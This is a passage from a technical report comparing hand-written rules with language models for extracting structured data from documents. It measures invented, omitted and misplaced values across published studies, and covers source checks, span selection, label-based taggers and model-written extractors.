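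The tools also made more errors in different categories. The regular expressions correctly identified 45 of 47 completely blocked arteries, and Llama identified 36. Llama correctly identified 114 of 117 arteries with a narrowing of 70% to 99%, and the regular expressions identified 99. Llama was rarely off by more than one category, so it probably placed most of the blocked arteries it missed in the 70% to 99% group. Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues count both groups as obstructive disease in every artery, so these errors may matter less than the exact-match results suggest.

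These results do not measure false fills, because the answer key had a category for every artery in the comparison. Only one radiologist read each report, so some of the apparent errors may be differences of opinion.

In the farm interviews that Kwak and colleagues studied, the main difference was in omissions. They ran a rule-based system and the model OpenChat 3.5 on the same automatic transcripts of nine interviews, which averaged 4,700 words:

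| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with a trained grammar parser | 66.6% | 44.6% | 52.7% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 72.5% | 67.4% | 69.4% |

In an interview, the question names the field and the answer supplies the value, sometimes several turns later. The rules often failed to connect the two. They missed herbicides that were not in their lists. When a dairy farmer gave the protein and butterfat percentages of the milk as "4" and "3", they returned nothing because a rule required a unit. The rule writers included that requirement to prevent false fills, accepting more omissions in exchange for fewer wrong values.

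Even so, a third of the values that the rules returned were wrong. One was "pits", which the rules recorded as the farm's technique for handling manure instead of its manure storage. The model also misplaced values. It listed radish as a tillage method because the farmer grew a cover crop called tillage radish. Unlike the rules, the model also invented values, including details of a crop rotation.

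The model's precision would have been lower without a filter that discarded text values sharing no word with the transcript. The filter did not check numbers or yes/no answers. The two systems differed significantly in recall and F1 but not in precision. The exact size of the gap between them is uncertain because the comparison used only nine interviews.

Other comparisons found that models had lower precision than rules. *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients* extracted physical activity from the notes of a telehealth service. Mistral frequently produced false positives, and the rules had higher precision and F1. *Evaluating Lexical Extraction in Hiberno-English* converted a printed dictionary of Irish English into a database. The model found more of the information in complex entries but sometimes added text, while the rules' output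 could still be traced to the page. The Lisbon result, in which the models had better precision and recall, therefore does not hold generally.

### How much depends on the rules

*Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis* (Nair and Shraga, 2026) tested regular expressions and open models on passages from American companies' annual reports. The regular expressions had F1 scores between 0% and 16% on the four financial fields, while the best model reached 83.3% on cash holdings and 76.9% on research spending. The regular expressions may have scored low only because they were poorly written.

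On cash holdings, the expression had a precision of 12.5% and a recall of 3.03%, which is consistent with returning eight answers, one of them correct, when there were 33 to find. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right amount, the right year and the right label for whether the amount covered the whole company or a part of it. The program also discarded the amount whenever it could not find the year.

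Cash holdings usually appear in a balance sheet, where the year is a column heading. When the table is converted to plain text, the heading may end up far from the amount. A program that kept the table's columns would have been a much stronger baseline. The result is good evidence against searching flattened tables with a regular expression, but weak evidence against rules in general. In the artery study, regular expressions gave exact answers about as often as a 70-billion-parameter model.

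*Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* found that GPT-4 extracted disease behaviour about as well as hand-written rules did. The developers estimate that writing the rules took about two months of full-time work for disease behaviour and two more weeks for age at diagnosis. The GPT-4 prompt took about a day.

Rules can also look better in a test than they will in use. Tworek and colleagues wrote their rules after studying how the same three doctors recorded each item, and built the list of skin terms from 70 summaries per doctor. If a fourth doctor put the child's age in the second sentence, the rules would not find it. The diabetes researchers raise the same concern about their own rules, which they had tailored to one group of patients.

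Prompts written to reduce false positives can also make a model miss correct values, much as the farm rules did when a number had no unit. Nair and Shraga told Llama 3 8B what to ignore, such as borrowing limits that a company had not used. For short-term debt, precision rose from 44.1% to 52.2%, but recall fell from 37.1% to 22.6%. A fair comparison needs comparable effort on the rules and the prompts, and a final test on documents that neither the rule writers nor the prompt writers have seen.

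### Tests with newer models

Most of the models above have between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Researchers chose them because a hospital or company can run them on its own computers. Three studies from 2026 used frontier models, but none compared a frontier model's false-fill rate with that of hand-written rules.

The closest comparison is *Scout* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, August 2026), which used six document collections, including court opinions, financial filings and hurricane reports. In one test, an agent running on GPT-5.4 read every document in full. In another, the same kind of agent wrote programs that selected the relevant passages, and a language model then read only those passages. Average accuracy was 89.5% with the full documents and 73.9% with the programs. Reading the full documents was more accurate in all six collections, by 10 to 22 percentage points, but cost $0.32 per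 document instead of $0.016.

The programs only had to find the right passage, not produce the answer, and they still lost a good deal of accuracy. Lin and colleagues explain that the agent learned from a small sample of documents, so its programs often failed on the rest. Programs that return the answer directly can also go wrong when the answer depends on context. In one example, a program searched financial filings for "material weakness" and returned a false positive. A company may use that phrase to report that it found no such weakness. A machine wrote these programs from a few examples, so they may be worse than rules that an expert has refined for two months.

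*ExtractBench Pro* (November 2026) compares coding agents with commercial extraction services and shows that frontier models still make errors on difficult documents. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, extracting 61% of documents perfectly, followed by GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex agent with 59%. A single wrong field makes a document imperfect, so the share of correct fields can be much higher. The measure does not distinguish invented values from omissions.

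In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) looked more closely at blank fields. He had GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4 nano, answer 17 questions about each of 1,500 hospital discharge summaries with "yes", "no" or "not documented". He worded the prompt three ways and measured how well the answers agreed, using a version of kappa for unordered categories. The median kappa was 0.69 for one model and 0.68 for the other, so the larger model was no more consistent overall.

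Merging "no" with "not documented" removed most of the disagreement between the prompts. Their answers had differed mostly on whether a note ruled a finding out or never mentioned it, not on whether the note reported the finding. If the note never mentions the finding, "no" is a false fill. The test had no human answer key, so it does not show how often each prompt made that error.

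## Checking values against the source

A program can catch many invented values after extraction by searching the document for each one. This source check works the same way whichever tool returned the value:

1. Convert the document and the value to a common form, for example with small letters throughout and single spaces between words.
2. Search the converted document for the value as a whole word or number, so that "89" does not match part of "089".
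3. If the value occurs, record its position. The conversion can shift positions, so the program also has to keep track of where each character stood in the original.
4. If the value does not occur, either reject it by putting null in its place, or flag it for a person to look at.

The table applies this check to possible answers for the sample angiography report:

| Field | Returned value | Correct? | Result of the search |
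|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | R. Sousa | yes | found |
| Date of examination | 2026-05-03 | yes | not found |
| FFR, left anterior descending | 0.89 | yes | not found |
| FFR, circumflex | 0.92 | no, invented | not found |
| FFR, circumflex | 089 | no, misplaced | found |
| Treatment | medication | yes | not found |
| Treatment | stent | no | found |

The check catches the invented 0.92, but it makes two kinds of error. It rejects correct values that appear in a different form in the report, such as 0.89 when the report has "089". It also accepts text copied from the report into the wrong field, such as the other artery's measurement. It makes both errors in the treatment field, where it rejects the correct value "medication" because the word appears nowhere in the report, and accepts "stent" because the report contains "no stent". Morgado and colleagues had both problems with their source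 check on real coronary reports.

Rejecting a correct value such as 0.89 leaves a row with no measurement for an artery that the doctor did measure, so flagging the value is safer if someone has time to review it. The check cannot find omissions, because a null field contains no value to search for in the source.

### Other ways of writing the same value

To reduce wrong rejections, the program can search for several forms of each value. Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026) use this method in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*. Claude Sonnet 4 extracts figures on perovskite solar cells from scientific papers, and a program then searches the PDF for each number. For an efficiency of 21.3%, it accepts "21.3", "21.30", the rounded "21%" and the fraction "0.213". For 0.548 volts, it also accepts "548", the same voltage in millivolts. It removes any number that it cannot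 find in one of these forms.

Each additional form of a value that the search accepts also makes it easier for an invented value to pass. If a paper gives only "21%" and the model returns 21.3%, a search that allows rounding accepts the invented decimal. Chance matches also become more likely. If a paper mentions ten of the 15 whole percentages from 11% to 25%, the rounding rule would accept about two thirds of the efficiencies that a model could invent in that range.

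A program can limit this risk by trying the strictest comparison first and recording which one succeeded. *PaliBench* (2026), a translation benchmark, used four stages to check passages that GPT-5 mini had extracted from two English translations of Buddhist texts. The program looked for an exact match, then ignored differences in punctuation and spacing, then allowed for passages that the translator had abbreviated, and finally followed references to other texts. About 95% of the passages matched in the first two stages. About 80 passages (0.2%) did not match at any stage, and the benchmark leaves them out.

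### Removing citations that are not in the judgment

Piccioli and colleagues measured how well a source check works on the citations that DeepSeek V3 extracted from Italian tax-court judgments. Their program keeps a citation of a law, a court decision or an administrative document if any of three searches succeeds:

1. **Text.** It looks for the citation in the judgment, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation.
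2. **Identifier.** Linkoln, a program that recognises Italian legal citations, converts the citation and all those in the judgment to standard identifiers, which the program then compares.
3. **Number and year.** For "Cassazione n. 26689/2022", it looks for 26689 and then for 2022 within 100 characters of it.

Legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number or identifier. The program keeps a principle only if its name appears both in the judgment and on a list of 182 principles. Two tax-law experts compiled the list without using the 50 test judgments.

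They then checked all 264 citations that the model had extracted from those 50 judgments:

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Genuine | 7 | 226 | 233 |

The filter reduced the share of hallucinated citations from 11.7% to 0.9% but also removed 3% of the genuine ones. With only 50 judgments, the remaining share could be as high as 2.3%. Both remaining hallucinated citations were to court decisions, and each named the wrong court but had a number and year that matched figures in the judgment.

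Of the 31 hallucinations, 20 were principles, although the model had listed only 29 principles. In 12 of those 20 cases, the words were in the judgment but did not name a legal principle. Under this report's definitions, those 12 are misplacements, which leaves 19 inventions among the 264 citations, or 7.2%. A text search alone would have accepted the misplacements, so the list of principles was needed to catch them.

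The filter does not test whether a citation belongs to the legal question under which the model listed it. After filtering, two experts considered 73% and 74% of the citations relevant to their questions. Most of the irrelevant citations did appear in the judgment, so the filter had removed nearly all the invented ones but left many citations under the wrong question.

### Labels, quotations, ranges and sums

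Finding misplaced values requires checks on what surrounds a value or how it relates to other fields. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, combine several such checks into a score. In their made-up example, an insurance claim has a total of €1,234.56 next to the label "Total Due:", and the model either returns it correctly or swaps two digits. The last column of the table extends the example to a misplacement, in which the model returns a subtotal of €1,028.80 from elsewhere on the page:

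| Check | Weight | €1,234.56 | €1,243.56 | €1,028.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text is in the document | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Value is next to the expected label | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value is a well-formed amount | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value is in a plausible range | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Weighted score** | | **1.00** | **0.30** | **0.60** |

The **label check** separates the subtotal from the total. But a correct total also scores 0.60 if the document calls it "Balance" and that word isn't on the list of labels. In the sample angiography report, the check can require that the nearest artery name before a measurement match the field, which would reject 089 for the circumflex artery. Tables are harder to check because converting the page to plain text can leave a column heading far from its values.

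Another way to catch misplacements is to **require a quotation**. The model returns the passage that supports each value, and a program checks that the passage is in the document, contains the value and names the right artery or product. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), a language model supplied a quotation for each fact it extracted from climate papers. A program counted a quotation as hallucinated if its similarity to the PDF's text fell below a threshold. It flagged 6.1% of the facts at a threshold of 70 out of 100 and 7.7% at 80.

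Approximate matching can accept a quotation that contains an invented value. Suppose a model quotes the sample report as "Circumflex artery: slight irregularities, FFR 0.92". The first 40 of the 50 characters are genuine. Its similarity score, calculated as it was for "insulation" and "insulin", is 2 × 40 / 90, or 89 out of 100, so the quotation passes despite the invented measurement. Numbers in a quotation therefore need an exact match, even where approximate matching is enough for the surrounding words. A genuine quotation may also fail to support the extracted value, as Scidonia found for many of the relationships that GPT-5.4 extracted from Wikipedia.

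**Range checks** find values that are impossible or very unusual. An upper limit of 1 on FFR would flag a value of 89 but not an invented 0.92. Shabih and colleagues discard solar cells with an efficiency of 27.5% or more, or a voltage of 1.56 volts or more, mainly to exclude other types of device. These limits would also discard a real record-breaking cell.

**Arithmetic checks** compare fields with each other. On an invoice, the line items should add up to the subtotal, and the subtotal plus tax should equal the total. Shabih and colleagues use the formula for a solar cell's efficiency, which under standard light is

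efficiency (%) = current density × voltage × fill factor (%) / 100

The current density is in milliamperes per square centimetre, and the fill factor measures how close the cell comes to its theoretical maximum power. The formula gives 21.12% for a cell with a current density of 24.0, a voltage of 1.10 and a fill factor of 80%. The program allows a difference of 0.2 percentage points, so it would accept a reported efficiency of 21.3%. If the model had taken a voltage of 1.05 from another cell in the same paper, the formula would give 20.16% and the program would discard the entry. A source check would have accepted that voltage, because it is in the paper.

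In the finished database, 99.6% of the model's entries satisfy the formula, compared with 82.2% of those that people entered by hand in an older database. The program had already discarded the model's entries that failed, so this difference does not show that the model was more accurate. Many of the manual entries may fail because people recorded averages over several cells. Without these filters, Shabih and colleagues measured the model's precision at over 90%, and they expect the filters to raise it.

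An arithmetic check misses a wrong value that still makes the amounts add up. If an invoice has a subtotal and a total but no printed tax, a model can subtract the subtotal from the total and return the difference as the tax. The sum will be right even if the difference was a delivery charge.

### Testing the claim of "zero hallucination"

Răduță and colleagues at the software company FlowX.AI argue that a model will always be able to invent text, but that the system around it can stop inventions from reaching users. Their design adds a language model as a judge, refuses to answer when the scores are low, and monitors the results over time. They acknowledge that some hallucinations will still get through. In their illustration, which uses made-up figures for an insurance company, the hallucination rate falls from 28% to 8%.

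They also ran a real test with a simplified program that matched values against the source and checked sums but did not look for labels. The test used RAGTruth, a collection of answers by older language models in which people had marked every unsupported passage. An answer counted as hallucinated if it had at least one such passage.

The program did best on 900 texts that models had written from structured records, with a precision of 65.4%, a recall of 95.2% and an F1 of 77.6%. Răduță and colleagues call this a strong result. But their published rates imply that about 578 of the 900 texts, or 64%, were hallucinated. A program that simply flagged every text would have a precision of 64% and a recall of 100%, and so

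F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 1 / (0.64 + 1) ≈ 78%.

The real program came close to doing that, flagging about 841 texts and passing about 59, of which about 28 were hallucinated. The full test had 2,700 responses, including summaries and answers to questions. Discarding the half with the lowest scores raised the share of responses without a hallucination from 65.1% to 76.0%, so nearly a quarter of the remaining responses still had one.

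Language models were better than the matching program at judging whether answers were hallucinated. The usual measure is the probability that a hallucinated answer gets a worse score than a clean one, which would be 50% by chance. It was 64.0% for the matching program, 84.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 84.3% for GPT-5.4 mini. Averaging a language model's score with the program's gave slightly worse results than using the language model alone.

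This task is harder than checking an invoice total because one unsupported phrase anywhere in a long text counts as a failure. The results are therefore weak evidence about checks on single fields, but they don't support a claim of "zero".

The argument for layers of checks also depends on their misses being unrelated. If they are, two checks that each miss 5% of errors would together miss only 0.25%. But if a text recogniser has wrongly added "FFR 0.92" to the circumflex line, the source check, the label check and the range check will all accept it.

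### Tools that return positions

A recorded position lets a person go straight from a value to its place in the document. LangExtract, a free software library that Google engineers released in July 2025, adds positions to a language model's output. The user describes the items to extract and gives a few worked examples. The model returns the wording of each item, and LangExtract searches the document for that wording to find its position.

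*Introducing LangExtract* (Goel and Kiraly, 2025) states that the library maps every extracted item to its exact character positions in the source text. But according to the library's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, a model may return an item from the worked examples instead of the document. When LangExtract cannot find an item in the document, it sets the item's position to `None` but keeps the item in the results. Users have to filter out such items themselves, which takes one line of code.

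The position LangExtract gives covers only the item's wording. The model can also attach attributes, which Goel and Kiraly say may come from its general knowledge. In one example from the documentation, a model reading a sentence about "Lady Juliet" could add that she is a daughter of the Capulet family. An invented value can therefore look verified. If a model returns "Circumflex artery" as the item and an FFR of 0.92 as its attribute, LangExtract will find the artery's exact position even though the measurement is nowhere in the report.

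HexDocs' *Alignment and Spans*, a guide to a separate version of LangExtract for the Elixir programming language, describes the search in more detail and warns that attributes are untrusted. Each item gets one of four statuses:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| exact | the document contains all the words in a row |
| lesser | the document contains only the opening words |
| fuzzy | at least 75% of the words match, close enough together |
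| not found | no passage is similar enough |

With the default settings, the invented quotation "Circumflex artery: slight irregularities, FFR 0.92" would count as "lesser", and its position would cover only the genuine words. A user who removes only items without a position would keep it. The guide recommends comparing each item with the text at its recorded position wherever the wording must be exact.

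Positions can also point to the wrong mention of a value. If a report mentions 0.89 twice and the model extracts it once, this version records the first mention, even if the model took the number from the second.

### Positions written by the model

If a model is asked for a value's position in the source, the position it writes is generated text, just like the value, and can also be wrong. Models process tokens and have no direct access to character numbers. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which a model gave inaccurate start and end positions, so the researchers went back to searching for the text. *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction* (2026) also rejects model-written positions as unreliable. Its model returns the wording and an occurrence number, such as 2 for the second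 time the words appear, and a program works out the position.

A program can check a position by comparing the text there with the value. In the third line of the sample report, "089" occupies characters 58 to 60. If the model gives 54 to 56, the program finds "FFR" there and detects the mistake. This test cannot detect a wrong occurrence number, because the text is the same at each occurrence.

The programs also have to count positions in the same units. Many store an accented letter as two bytes, so in "café au lait", "au" starts one place later when counted in bytes than in characters. Marking the exact words remains difficult for commercial systems, as the low word-level scores in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark show.

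### Probabilities, second opinions and human review

Source checks help little with inferred fields, so developers also look for signs of model uncertainty or get a second opinion.

One possible sign is a low **token probability**. Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, extracted disability percentages and compensation amounts from Argentine court rulings on traffic accidents, mainly with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. For each answer they took the lowest probability of any of its tokens,

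*p*<sub>min</sub> = min(*p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*n*</sub>),

and looked for a threshold below which answers were likely to be wrong. They found none. Some correct answers had a very low minimum and some wrong ones a high one, and they concluded that the method was insufficient on its own.

One reason may be that a token's probability also depends on wording. A model can split its probability between "0.89" and "089", so each looks uncertain even though both come from the right line. The study tested one simple formula on models that are now old, so other uses of probabilities may work better.

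Probabilities were more informative for a trained tagger, which chooses among a few labels. Wang (2026), in *Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets*, classed a tweet as hard if the tagger gave any of its labels a probability below 90%. The tagger's F1 was 63.2% on the hard tweets and 87.0% on the others.

Wang also tested a second pass by the same model. Gemma 4 26B extracted names and dates from the hard tweets, then answered a separate question about whether each one was of the type it had assigned. Removing the items it rejected raised precision and lowered recall, and F1 changed by only 0.03 points. A model that misreads a phrase once may misread it again. The judges' better results in Răduță and colleagues' test came from newer models checking the work of older ones.

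**Comparing models or runs** exposes errors that vary better than errors that recur, so disagreement is a more useful signal than agreement. Piccioli and colleagues found that separate runs of DeepSeek V3 fabricated different citations. Comparing two runs would therefore expose many of them, but it would also flag many genuine citations, because the runs often chose different ones. But in Usman's test with required fields, GPT-5.5 invented a customer's mood for every support ticket, and repeated runs could easily agree on "frustrated".

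Human reviewers are slow and can disagree widely. Thirteen specialists corrected draft entries for Shabih and colleagues' solar-cell database, and all the annotators agreed fully in only 13% of cases. When a paper described several solar cells, they often disagreed about which one a number belonged to. A source check also misses numbers assigned to the wrong cell.

Automatic checks can reduce how much people have to review. In the made-up hospital test, the language model returned 180 values, of which 27 were invented and 21 were wrong in other ways. Suppose a source check flags all 27 invented values and 13 correct values that are written differently in the reports. A reviewer then checks 40 values instead of 180. If the other 21 errors are numbers that appear in the reports but were put in the wrong fields, they all pass, and 15% of the 140 accepted values are wrong. To estimate that error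 rate, the hospital would also have to review a random sample of the accepted values.

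## Dividing the work between rules and models

Source checks look for errors after a tool has returned its values. Developers can prevent some of those errors by choosing which steps to give to a model and which to a program. Some values need no extraction because a database already holds them.

### Looking the value up instead

In March 2025 the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, used language models to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained the code and reported in June that the tool had listed more than a thousand contracts as worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

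The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. It used one prompt to extract the contract number, the "total contract value" and other details, and a second to determine whether the department could do without the contract. In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica counted around 1,100 contracts at $34 million and noted that accurate contract data was already available in public databases such as USASpending.

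ProPublica calls the amounts hallucinated but mostly attributes them to other errors. Some documents were outdated versions of contracts that listed misleadingly large amounts. In other cases the model took an irrelevant number from the page. Checking that each amount appeared in the source would not have caught either error. These causes do not explain why one figure came up so often, so some of the amounts may have been invented. Counting how often each value occurred would have exposed the problem.

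Sahil Lavingia, the engineer who wrote the code, acknowledged the errors and said the department's staff later corrected them. In one case, involving a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, the first prompt returned "not found" for every field, and the second still marked the contract for cancellation. A correct null therefore helps only if the next step treats it as missing information.

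A lookup would have needed only the contract number from the document:

1. A regular expression finds the contract number.
2. A program looks it up in the database and checks that the supplier's name matches.
3. The program returns the recorded amount and its date, or null if there is no match.

The name check matters because one misread digit can retrieve the real amount of a different contract. The database can also be wrong or out of date, and it can't be used to answer questions about the contract's wording.

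### Rules first, then a model for the failures

If the value is only in the document, one option is to run rules on every document and send a model only those where the rules find nothing. Bendová, Knap and colleagues did this with Slovak criminal verdicts in *What Are the Facts?* (2025). They wanted to extract the passage that describes what the offender did, which usually stands between set phrases such as "is found guilty that" and "thus". Courts often put spaces between the letters of these phrases ("t h u s"), so the researchers wrote regular expressions that allow for the spaces.

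They tested each method on 400 verdicts that law students had annotated:

| Method | Returned a passage | At least 95% of characters match | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regular expressions | 40.5% | 34.5% | 2.0% |
| Flexible regular expressions | 97.0% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.75% | 91.75% | 91.75% |
| Flexible expressions, then Gemini | 99.5% | 92.0% | 11.5% |

The first column gives the success rate, which does not measure the quality of the text. The flexible expressions returned 388 passages, of which 358 matched closely. The other 30 were poor, but they stayed in the results because Gemini ran only where the rules had returned nothing. It filled ten of those twelve gaps, all with close matches.

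The combination beat Gemini alone by one verdict on close matches and did far worse on exact matches. Small differences in where a passage starts or ends may not matter to a researcher who sorts crimes by type, but they would matter to someone quoting the court.

Gemini copied the source less exactly than the table suggests. Although the prompt required exact copying, only 26 of 100 raw answers were identical to the source, and another 71 were 95% to 99% similar. A program therefore found the matching passage in each verdict and stored that text instead. This step, rather than the order of rules and model, keeps invented wording out of the database.

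Running rules first also saved very little money. Bendová and colleagues calculated that Gemini cost $0.49 per 1,000 verdicts, so it could have processed their whole collection of 112,864 verdicts for about $55. At that price, it makes more sense to run both methods on every document and review the disagreements, which would expose many of the rules' poor matches.

The two methods can still fail together. The prompt listed the set phrases that the rules used, and Gemini returned nothing for 12% of 200 deliberately difficult verdicts, mostly because their wording did not fit the prompt.

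### Selecting a span by number

A model can also choose the text without writing it:

1. A program numbers the lines or words of the document.
2. The model returns the numbers of those that contain the value, or 0 if there is none.
3. The program rejects any number that does not exist and copies the text at the others.

For the circumflex artery in the sample angiography report, the model should return 0. It cannot write 0.92, but it can still choose the line above, which contains the other artery's measurement.

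*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways for a model to answer questions from hospital guidelines, either giving the numbers of the relevant lines or copying out sentences. The 96 questions included which blood tests are essential for a patient admitted with acute kidney injury. With GPT-OSS 120B, the selected lines contained 94% of the words in the correct answers, compared with 83% for copying. But only 54% of the words in the selected lines belonged to the correct answers, compared with 79% of the copied words. The correct answers were made of guideline lines, which probably helped line selection.

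Clinicians rated 4.2% of the line-based answers as irrelevant. They found no major omissions, but 6.2% of the answers had major additions, meaning genuine guideline text that the question did not call for. The amount of surplus text grew with document length. On national guidelines averaging over 5,000 words, GPT-5 mini selected 441 words per question, while the correct answers averaged 28.

Whole lines are also too coarse for most database fields. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) makes the same point about numbered sentences, which cannot mark a span of arbitrary length. Smaller units make the model's task harder. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* compared three ways for Llama 3.3 70B to mark names in a text:

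| What the model returned | F1 |
|---|---|
| Character positions, which it had to work out itself | 27.7% |
| Character positions, with numbers inserted before each word | 70.0% |
| The wording of the name, which a program then searched for | 81.7% |

The inserted numbers may interfere with how the model processes the sentence. Without them, models give positions inaccurately even after training. Zhan and colleagues trained eight models to give character positions, and the models reached an average F1 of 53.9%, compared with 91.9% when they put brackets around the names.

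*Strategies for Span Labeling* also introduces LogitMatch, a form of constrained decoding that makes the model copy values from the source. The first token of a value must occur in the source. After that, the model can only continue with the text that follows or close the quotation marks. In one sentence, the source had "Saint - Gaudens" with spaces around the hyphen. An unconstrained model changed this to "Saint-Gaudens", which a program could not find in the source, whereas LogitMatch kept the spaces. Llama's F1 on names with LogitMatch was 79.8%, about two points lower than without the constraint.

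LogitMatch needs control over decoding, which developers have when they run the model themselves but usually lack when they use a commercial service. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) describes a related method that switches between copying and ordinary generation. This method suits answers that mix quotations with new text, but the new text can still contain invented information.

### Taggers that accept new labels

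A conventional tagger needs new training data for each new type of item. GLiNER, a family of small taggers, avoids this by taking the labels as part of its input. According to *GLiNER Guard* (2026), it scores candidate spans against descriptions of the labels instead of generating text. Extraction then has three steps:

1. The user supplies the document and labels such as "name of the operating doctor".
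2. The network gives each pair of span and label a score.
3. A program keeps the pairs above a threshold and copies out the spans.

If no span passes the threshold, the field stays empty, so GLiNER does not have to generate a null. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition*, compared it with language models small enough for a laptop. The scores are F1 values for names that had to match exactly:

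| Tool | Parameters | News sentences | Social media | Long articles | Unreadable outputs, long articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER-large | 460 million | 73.9% | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 596 million | 40.8% | 23.6% | 24.3% | 27% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 75.3% | 50.6% | 68.4% | 0% |

GLiNER did far better than a language model of similar size and about as well as one almost nine times larger. The test did not include much larger models. The unreadable outputs came from a model that failed to finish its JSON, which cannot happen with a tagger.

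GLiNER's errors are missed names, wrong boundaries and wrong labels. Its F1 on product names in social media was only 42.2%. *Just Pass Twice* (2026) suggests that a general reason for such limits is that networks with under a billion parameters may encode less knowledge of the world.

The scores can help decide which values a person should check. In Chaganti's tests, a correct span scored higher than a wrong one in 76% to 86% of pairs, but the scores were much too high to serve as probabilities. Choosing a threshold therefore requires labelled documents. Discarding low-scoring spans usually raised F1 by one to six points, and by 13 to 14 points for GLiNER-medium on the two harder collections.

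Zaratiana, Pasternak and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *GLiNER2* to whole schemas, including fields whose values come from a fixed list. GLiNER2's F1 on names in five specialised subjects was 59.0%, against 59.9% for the older model GPT-4o, but they did not test how well it fills a schema. Values chosen from a fixed list are not guaranteed to be copied from the text, and these fields also need an escape value.

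A closed list prevents a system from returning values that don't exist, but the system can still choose the wrong value from the list. When Born and colleagues tested medical coding, two specialised systems returned no invented codes, unlike the general language models. One of the two, the winner of a 2025 competition, still had a precision of only 77.3%.

### Code written by a model

A model can also write the extractor instead of extracting the values itself, which suits documents with a repeated layout. *PACE* (2026), for example, uses a model once for each web publisher to work out the page structure, and a fixed program then extracts from all of that publisher's pages.

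The safety of this design depends on how developers test the code. Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026), in *ENOKI*, developed rules that split sentences into facts, such as (Ellesmere Port, is home to, several large manufacturing businesses). In the later stage of the work, each round went as follows:

1. A coding agent received the current rules and groups of facts that they had missed or wrongly returned.
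2. It proposed a new rule or a change to an old one.
3. A program ran the rules with and without the change on two random samples of 2,000 sentences.
4. It accepted the change only if a combined score rose in both samples and precision fell by no more than 0.75 points in either.

The score was F1 + 0.25 × coverage, where coverage increases as more of the different relations in the text are found. Each rule had to raise the score in both samples, which filtered out rules that fitted only one by chance. The process ended after four rejections in a row and left 35 rules, which now run unchanged.

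Rykov and colleagues use the extracted facts to find unsupported statements in machine-written answers. On one collection, extraction and checking took 0.09 seconds per sentence when the rules extracted the facts and 7.88 seconds when GPT-OSS 120B did. The F1 for spotting unsupported sentences was 63.5% with the rules and 76.4% with the model. On another collection the rules scored higher, at 63.8% against 56.4%. These scores measure the whole checking system, so they are only indirect evidence about the extraction.

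The rules copy the subject and object of each fact from the sentence, but the wording of the relation can come from the rule itself. The rules also depend on a statistical parser, which can parse a sentence incorrectly. A language model produced the reference facts for the later stage, so the gate may have favored rules that reproduced that model's mistakes.

An agent can write several versions of the same extractor. In *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (2025), the agent is asked to write one version with strict patterns to maximise precision and another with broad patterns to maximise recall. Values that only the broad version returns would be natural candidates for review.

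Code is a poor choice when layouts vary widely. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested extraction on 5,680 invoices from hundreds of suppliers, many with badly recognised text. Regular expressions got 20.3% of the key fields right, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 80.0%. The paper's text gives the gap as 80 points, but it is about 60. A third version, in which fixed code called the model for each extraction, also reached 80.0%. Its steps always ran in the same order, but the model still wrote the values and could invent them.

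Where code works, it soon pays for itself. Trooskens and colleagues calculate the break-even point as

*n* = tokens to write the code / tokens saved per document.

In their test on a different task, turning requests into function calls, writing the code took 9,600 tokens and each direct call to the model took 552. After about 17 requests, using the code took fewer tokens in total.

Developers should read model-written code for default values before using it, because a default can put invented values in the output. For example, if the code returns "EUR" whenever an invoice shows no currency, a test set of only euro invoices will not reveal the error. The code can also stop working when a supplier changes its layout, and a sudden rise in nulls from that supplier is a useful warning sign.

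### Which designs make invention impossible

| Design | Can it return a value that the document lacks? | Main remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | yes, because the value comes from the database | wrong or outdated record |
| Rules, then a freely writing model | yes, wherever the model runs | inventions, poor matches from the rules |
| The same, with source text replacing the model's wording | no | wrong passage, wrong boundaries |
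| Span by number, or LogitMatch | no | wrong span, surplus text, omissions |
| GLiNER-type tagger | no for spans, yes for fixed lists | wrong label, omissions |
| Model-written code | no if it only returns matches, yes if it has defaults or calls a model | failure on unfamiliar layouts |

"No" applies only to the text that the tool received, before any normalisation.

### Choosing by expected cost

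A tool that cannot invent values may still be the worse choice if it misses many. For each field, a developer can estimate the total cost of each design:

expected cost = (*F* + *W*) × *c*<sub>false</sub> + *O* × *c*<sub>omission</sub> + *R* × *c*<sub>review</sub>

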